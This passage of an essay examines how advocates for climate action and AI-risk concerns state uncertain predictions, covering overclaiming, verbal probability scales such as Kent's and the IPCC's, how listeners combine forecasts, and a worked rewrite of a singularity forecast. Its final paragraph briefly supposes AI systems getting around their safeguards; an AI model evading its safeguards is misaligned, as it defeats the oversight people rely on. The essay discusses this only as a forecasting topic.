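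*Merchants of Certainty*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, makes nearly the opposite complaint about climate advocates. Its title plays on *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), in which Naomi Oreskes, one of the researchers behind the least-drama argument, and Erik Conway described how industry had exaggerated the uncertainty of climate science. The essay says that advocates then came to treat uncertainty itself as a form of denial. One of its examples is a scenario designed for comparing climate models, which scientists began to call "business as usual" although it assumes that coal use per person will grow sixfold by 2100. In 2018 *The Guardian* announced that the world had 12 years to limit "climate change catastrophe". The underlying report had given 2030 as the approximate deadline for limiting warming to 1.5°C, which is a target chosen by diplomats and not the point where catastrophe begins.

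The essay is less fair about studies of single weather events. It objects that researchers described an Indian heat wave as 30 times more likely because of climate change, when climate change had made it only about one degree hotter. But one degree of warming can make a heat wave 30 times more likely. Suppose the hottest day of the year varies along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.93°C. One degree of warming then turns a temperature reached about once in 3,000 years into one reached about once in 100. "Thirty times" isn't an exaggeration, although a reader who sees only that figure may imagine much more warming.

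It is hard to say whether claiming certainty helped the 1.5°C campaign. Asterisk's essay accepts that the campaign arguably worked, since President Biden adopted the target and his administration passed large subsidies for clean energy. It also notes that emissions have kept rising, governments are abandoning commitments, and trust in climate scientists may be declining. Many things other than overclaiming could explain all this. The essay's best point is that advocates never needed to claim certainty, because an uncertain but serious risk was already a good reason to cut emissions.

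The two criticisms are compatible, because one is mostly about scientists' projections and the other about how advocates and some researchers used them. An advocate who exaggerated to make up for the scientists' caution would cancel out the error only by luck, and listeners would have no way to check. It would be better to say "the official range leaves out the collapse of ice sheets, so I think the true figure is higher", which corrects the bias and shows listeners how.

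### Does a movement gain from members who overclaim?

A movement might benefit from having a few members who overclaim, even if most shouldn't, because they make everyone else sound reasonable. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its *radical flank*. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments on its effect, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group, and the researchers varied whether another group in the same movement was radical in its agenda or its tactics.

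Support for the moderate group rose when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but not when it only had a radical agenda. Although the description of the moderates stayed the same, participants saw the moderates as less radical by contrast, and so identified with them and supported them more.

These experiments varied groups' agendas and tactics, not their confidence in a prediction. A similar contrast may well make a person who says "10%" sound sensible beside one who says "certain", but the result for agendas shows that not every kind of extremity helps. The experiments also measured support for a group, not belief in its claims. Since doubt about one member's claim can lower trust in the others, a movement could gain sympathy for its moderates while making people less inclined to believe them.

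A movement can also mislead the public by publicising only its most alarming findings and speakers, even if no member says anything false. John describes a similar problem in medicine. Of 96 studies of the antidepressant sertraline, 55 were funded and controlled by its manufacturer, Pfizer, and all 55 reported positive results. The results of the other 41 were far more mixed. John notes that such papers usually meet scientific standards individually, and that the problem is the results companies don't report.

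Careful members who benefit from a colleague's exaggeration still have to decide whether to correct it. Under a British government code, scientists should not mislead others about scientific matters or let them be misled. By that standard, careful members shouldn't stay silent because the exaggeration is useful.

### The speaker who is sincerely near certain

An advocate who thinks superhuman AI has a 30% chance of killing everyone, but says it almost certainly will in order to get attention, is exaggerating. For an advocate who does believe the stronger claim, softening it would be the kind of understatement that Soares warned against. But the evidence may not support even a sincere belief.

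| Credence the evidence supports | Speaker's own credence | What the speaker says | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | "95%" | Nothing |
| 30% | 95% | "95%" | Honest, but overclaims |
| 30% | 30% | "95%" | Overclaims and deceives |
| 95% | 95% | "It's possible" | Withholds a serious warning |

The honest speaker in the second row should re-examine the evidence and lower their credence. Until they are persuaded to, they should keep saying "95%", explain how they reached that figure, and mention that other informed people give much lower ones. Saying "30%" without believing it would be a lie, even though 30% is the right figure.

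How advocates should state a claim also depends on the role in which they speak. John imagines a climate scientist who sincerely believes that global warming is worse than feared, but whose evidence hasn't yet passed peer review. If her field's standards require that review, John thinks she would be wrong to assert this as a scientist, even if it is probably true, because the public expects scientists to report what has met scientific standards. She could still offer it as her own judgement, as Schneider recommended for subjective probabilities. AI researchers need to be particularly clear about which role they are speaking in, since a journalist can easily report a researcher's personal estimate of extinction risk as a laboratory's finding.

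Listeners usually can't tell whether a confident speaker is sincere, but speakers can check their own sincerity by asking what would happen if their private estimate became public. If they were sincere, it would confirm what they had already said. It would discredit an advocate who had called an outcome certain while privately giving it a 30% chance.

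## How can an uncertain prediction be worded so that it is understood?

Advocates who claim no more than the evidence supports can still mislead people, because listeners may take words such as "possible" and "likely" to mean very different odds than the speaker intended.

In March 1951 American intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, a senior State Department official asked what odds they had meant. Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls answering that his own estimate was about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers were as low as 20 to 80 and as high as 80 to 20.

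Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart that assigned odds to five phrases. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" 30% and "almost certainly not" 7%, each with a margin of 5 to 12 points. They had begun with eleven phrases, but their evidence didn't justify such fine distinctions, and readers wouldn't have noticed them.

They kept "possible" off this scale. Analysts were to use it, without adjectives, only for important events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate. But Kent admitted that many people also use "possible" for odds below 40, 30 or 20 percent. A speaker who follows his rule and calls a singularity possible means "I can't give you odds", but many listeners will hear "probably not". Even inside the intelligence services, aerial photo interpreters used "possible" for the explanation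 they thought most likely.

Kent never got the chart adopted. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought he was giving language a bogus precision. Wark's companion survey, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about most other phrases.

### The climate panel's scale

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, adopted a fixed scale of probability terms. It prints the scale in its reports and tells authors to follow it. "Virtually certain" means a probability above 99%, "very likely" above 90% and "likely" above 66%, with matching terms for low probabilities.

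Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand these terms. They showed 223 people 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked what probability the writers had intended. Some people saw only the words, some could also open the IPCC's table, and others saw a numerical range next to each term.

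| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median reading, no numbers in the sentence | Median reading, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Individual readings of "likely" and "very likely" varied a great deal, even though the medians look reassuring. A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Being able to consult the table helped only a little.

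The result for "very unlikely" may exaggerate the problem, because some sentences with negative terms were double negatives and people may have lost track of what was unlikely. One such sentence was about how unlikely it was that heat waves would *not* become more frequent.

But the general pattern held up in a later study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages, described in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016). In all 25 samples, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27% interpreted the terms as intended, and 40% did when they also saw the numbers.

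Budescu also suggested redefining the terms to match how people already use them, since the public uses "very likely" for a wider range of probabilities than the IPCC does. When he and his colleagues tried this on the British and Australian answers, about 40% were consistent with the new definitions, compared with 26% for the old ones. Both remedies help, but with either one, most readings still fall outside the intended range.

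*Lost in Translation?* cites evidence that people read the same phrase as a higher probability for a very bad outcome than for a more neutral one. "There is a chance of extinction" may therefore sound more probable than "there is a chance of rain", even if both speakers mean 10%.

### "Possible" and "not certain"

Two phrases can also convey similar odds but lead listeners to opposite conclusions. "It is possible" draws attention to the event happening, while "it is not certain" draws attention to it not happening. Psychologists call this the *directionality* of a phrase. In one experiment in *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions* (Teigen and Brun, 1999), people advised a patient to try a treatment when a cure was "possible", but not when it was "uncertain" that the treatment would help, although the phrases corresponded to the same probability.

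A phrase that directs attention towards an event can convey a lower probability than one that directs attention away from it. In experiments by Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022), reported in *Combining verbal forecasts*, people translated "a chance" as 42% on average and "not completely certain" as 52%. Yet they thought a speaker who said "a chance" was directing their attention towards the event, and one who said "not completely certain" was directing it away.

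Kent had noticed this problem with warnings. Under his chart, analysts who think something important has a 30% chance of happening should write "improbable", which sounds more dismissive than they intend. Writing "there is a 30% chance" avoids this, though a number also draws some attention to one outcome. When advisers in the 2022 experiments gave a stock a 30–40% chance of rising, people mostly thought they were pointing to a rise. A speaker who wants to be neutral can give both chances, as in "a 30% chance that it happens and a 70% chance that it doesn't".

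### When many people say "likely"

A movement's audience usually hears the same prediction from several people. In *Combining Probability Forecasts*, Robert Mislavsky and Celia Gaertig report eight studies, with 7,334 participants, of how people combine such forecasts. People tend to average numbers, so if two advisers both give a 60% chance, they stay at about 60%. If both advisers say "likely" instead, people are more apt to count each forecast as a further reason to expect the event and conclude that it is "very likely".

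Chicago Booth's *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds* describes a study in which two financial advisers both predicted that a share price would rise. When both advisers called the rise "rather likely", more than 29% of readers gave a more confident forecast than either adviser, compared with about 10% when the advisers used numbers. The effect also occurred with more than two advisers.

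Teigen and colleagues repeated the test with 597 people and added phrases that separate direction from probability. Participants heard one adviser and rated the chance of a rise on a scale of 1 to 10, then rated it again after a second adviser said exactly the same thing.

| What both advisers said | Average change after the second adviser |
|---|---|
| "30–40% likely" | +0.55 |
| "60–70% likely" | +0.50 |
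| "A chance" | +0.86 |
| "Rather likely" | +1.01 |
| "Rather unlikely" | −0.66 |
| "Not completely certain" | −0.52 |

The second adviser raised people's belief in the event when the phrase stressed that it might happen and lowered it when the phrase stressed that it might not, whatever odds the phrase conveyed. Numbers also had some of this effect, so giving figures reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

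A listener is sometimes right to become more confident when several people make the same forecast. Suppose the listener starts at 50%, and two people with entirely separate evidence each arrive at 70%. Each forecast has odds of 7 to 3, which multiply to 49 to 9, so the listener should move to about 84%. If both people rely on the same evidence, the listener should move only to 70%. With ten people, the listener should be more than 99.9% confident if their evidence is separate, and still 70% if it is shared.

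Members of a movement often rely on the same arguments, so they are usually closer to the second case, but listeners may not allow for this. Strueder and Windschitl note that people often fail to consider how independent their advisers are, although most of the earlier research tested only numerical forecasts. Ten members who each say "likely" could therefore leave an audience nearly certain, even though none of them exaggerated. Critics can have the opposite effect by repeating that the event is "not certain", even if they would give it the same probability as the members.

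Expressing probabilities in words can also hide disagreement. Teigen and colleagues found that people thought two advisers agreed when one said "a chance" and the other "rather likely", but thought they disagreed when one said 30–40% and the other 60–70%. Kent's colleagues had likewise thought they agreed with each other when they did not. A movement can avoid both problems by publishing its members' separate figures and explaining which evidence they share.

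### How likely, and on what evidence

The IPCC has a second scale, for *confidence*, which runs from very low to very high. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, base it on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and the degree of agreement. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, while confidence is how well supported a finding is, so a scientist can have high confidence that something is unlikely.

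Two forecasts with the same probability can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Suppose one rocket has succeeded in 60 of 100 launches and another in 3 of 5, and a forecaster uses these rates to give each a 60% chance of succeeding next time. If each rocket then fails on its next two launches, the first one's success rate drops to 59% and the second's to 43%.

Predictions of unprecedented events are more like the forecast for the second rocket, or worse, because there are no past cases at all to go on. Someone who says only "60%" doesn't tell listeners how easily that figure could change. If it could change a lot soon, they have a reason to prefer precautions they can reverse and to pay for more research before taking a drastic step. But if the speaker says only that "the evidence is thin", listeners don't know how likely the event is, so they can't tell whether to worry.

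Many readers find the two scales confusing. In *Confident, likely, or both?*, Janzwood mentions criticism that authors applied the framework inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales are unclear. In ordinary speech, "I have low confidence in this" suggests that the event probably won't happen. "I'd say 60%, but the evidence is thin and I could easily change my mind" is harder to misunderstand.

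It also helps to say what kind of probability the figure is. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, points out that the IPCC calculates its likelihoods by both frequentist and Bayesian methods, so they can't all be degrees of belief. He thinks they express only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis, according to some method. Someone predicting a singularity is nearly always giving a personal degree of belief and should say so.

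### The costs of numbers

In *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?*, Juanchich and Sirota review experiments in which the same people preferred to express uncertainty in words but to hear it in numbers. Kent suspected that analysts chose vague phrases to avoid responsibility. That is plausible, but in one study they also describe, basketball experts used words no more often when listeners had money at stake on their predictions.

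A numerical probability can be approximate, such as "about 60%" or "between 40% and 80%". This avoids the usual objection to numbers, false precision, which applies to a figure like "a 63% chance of a singularity by 2045" because it suggests a calculation that nobody can do. In the studies by Du and colleagues that Juanchich and Sirota cite, most people chose an interval such as 30–40% over an equally vague word.

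A more serious problem is that other people will quote the figure without the range or the explanation. Kent's office once had to produce tables of how a foreign power might divide its nuclear material among weapons that didn't exist yet. It printed a warning in red across the tables in case somebody separated them from the text. Movements that publish detailed scenarios could similarly label every page as a scenario. People can misquote words as well, but a misquoted "likely" is harder to notice because nobody knew exactly what it meant.

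Budescu and colleagues recommend pairing a word with a number, as in "likely (66–85%)". The number fixes the meaning, and the word helps readers who don't take in numbers easily. They also advise writers to define the event before giving its probability. Otherwise, two people who disagree about a "large, abrupt" change in an ocean current may be picturing different changes.

### Rewriting "inevitable by 2045"

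Suppose an advocate wants to improve the sentence "The singularity is inevitable and will come by 2045." All the figures below are invented.

The first problem is that people could argue forever about whether a singularity had happened. The advocate instead predicts machines that can do any office job as well and as cheaply as a person. Most believers mean more than this by a singularity, so anything else they expect to follow needs a separate prediction.

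Next, the advocate separates whether the event will happen from when, giving it a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2030, 60% by 2045 and 85% by 2100. The other 15% covers later dates and the chance that it never happens.

The advocate's figures allow for a 10% chance that a war or an international ban will seriously hold up development before 2045. They give the event a 65% chance by that date without such an interruption and a 15% chance with one. The overall figure is 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.15, or 60%.

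The advocate also chooses a result that would change their estimate. They think there is a 25% chance that the length of task AI systems can reliably finish will fail to double by the end of 2028. If it fails to double, they will lower their 2045 figure from 60% to 30%. To be consistent, they must also raise the figure to 70% if the length doubles, because 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.60. Someone who expects evidence against their prediction to lower their figure, but evidence for it to leave the figure unchanged, should already have a lower figure.

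Finally, they check the recommendation. They want governments to plan for people who would lose their jobs, and calculate that planning is worth its cost if the event has at least a 10% chance of happening by 2045. The full statement now reads:

> I think there is about a 60% chance that by 2045 machines will be able to do any office job as well and as cheaply as a person. I'd say 10% by the end of 2030 and 85% by 2100, so it may never happen. These figures are my judgement of how long recent progress in AI will last, and there is little evidence for the later dates. They allow for a 10% chance that a war or an international ban delays progress before 2045; without one, I'd say 65% by then. I'll raise my 2045 figure to 70% if the length of task that AI can reliably finish has doubled by the end of 2028, and lower it to 30% if it hasn't. Governments should start planning for lost jobs now,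 because that would be worth the cost even if the chance were only 10%.

Nobody will quote all of that. A usable short version is "There's about a 60% chance that machines will be able to do any office job by 2045, and governments should plan for that now." It leaves out the conditions and the fact that the evidence is thin, but it doesn't contradict either. Because the probability is part of the claim, a journalist would have to rewrite the sentence to remove it. Some editors will still prefer the original because it is shorter and more dramatic.

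People could score most of the new statement. The 10% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01 if the machines don't exist by the end of 2030 and 0.81 if they do. The 2045 forecast gets 0.16 if it comes true and 0.36 if it doesn't. The 65% figure counts only if no war or ban interferes. People could still disagree about what "any office job" and "reliably" mean, so the advocate should publish a list of jobs and a test of AI systems, and let somebody else judge the results.

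The recommendation is also easier to defend if the forecast changes. If progress stalls and the advocate lowers the figure to 30%, it will still be well above 10%, so governments will still have reason to plan. An advocate who had based the same request on inevitability would have to explain why governments should still plan for something that is no longer considered inevitable.

### Earning a record

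Since nobody can check a forecast for 2045 yet, a movement can make short-range forecasts to show how well its members judge the subject. It might publish probabilities every January for what AI systems will be able to do by December, how much companies will spend on computing, and which laws will pass.

Twenty forecasts are too few to measure calibration. A hundred can reveal serious overconfidence but not a small bias, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes 100 independent predictions at 70% will usually see between about 61 and 79 of them come true.

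The questions also have to be hard enough, because anyone can get an excellent Brier score by predicting that the sun will rise. The movement should therefore compare its score with that of a simple rule, such as "last year's trend will continue". If its members score 0.12 and the rule scores 0.10 on the same questions, they have shown no special insight. The movement also has to publish every forecast before the outcome is known, because outsiders can't learn much from a selection of successes.

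Even an excellent record may not help to settle the long-range question. Two forecasters might both expect AI to improve at its present rate until 2032, but one thinks it will then keep improving until machines can do every office job, while the other thinks it will level off. Until 2032 they make the same short-range forecasts and get the same scores, so outsiders can't use their records to choose between their predictions for 2045. Outsiders can learn from the scores only if the questions include some on which the two disagree, such as whether a particular obstacle will start to slow progress by 2029.

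Such questions may be hard to find for a catastrophe that has never happened. Forecasts of smaller failures, such as how often AI systems will get around their safeguards in the coming year, are more relevant than forecasts of the systems' capabilities. But two people could agree on all these forecasts and still disagree about whether such failures would ever lead to extinction.
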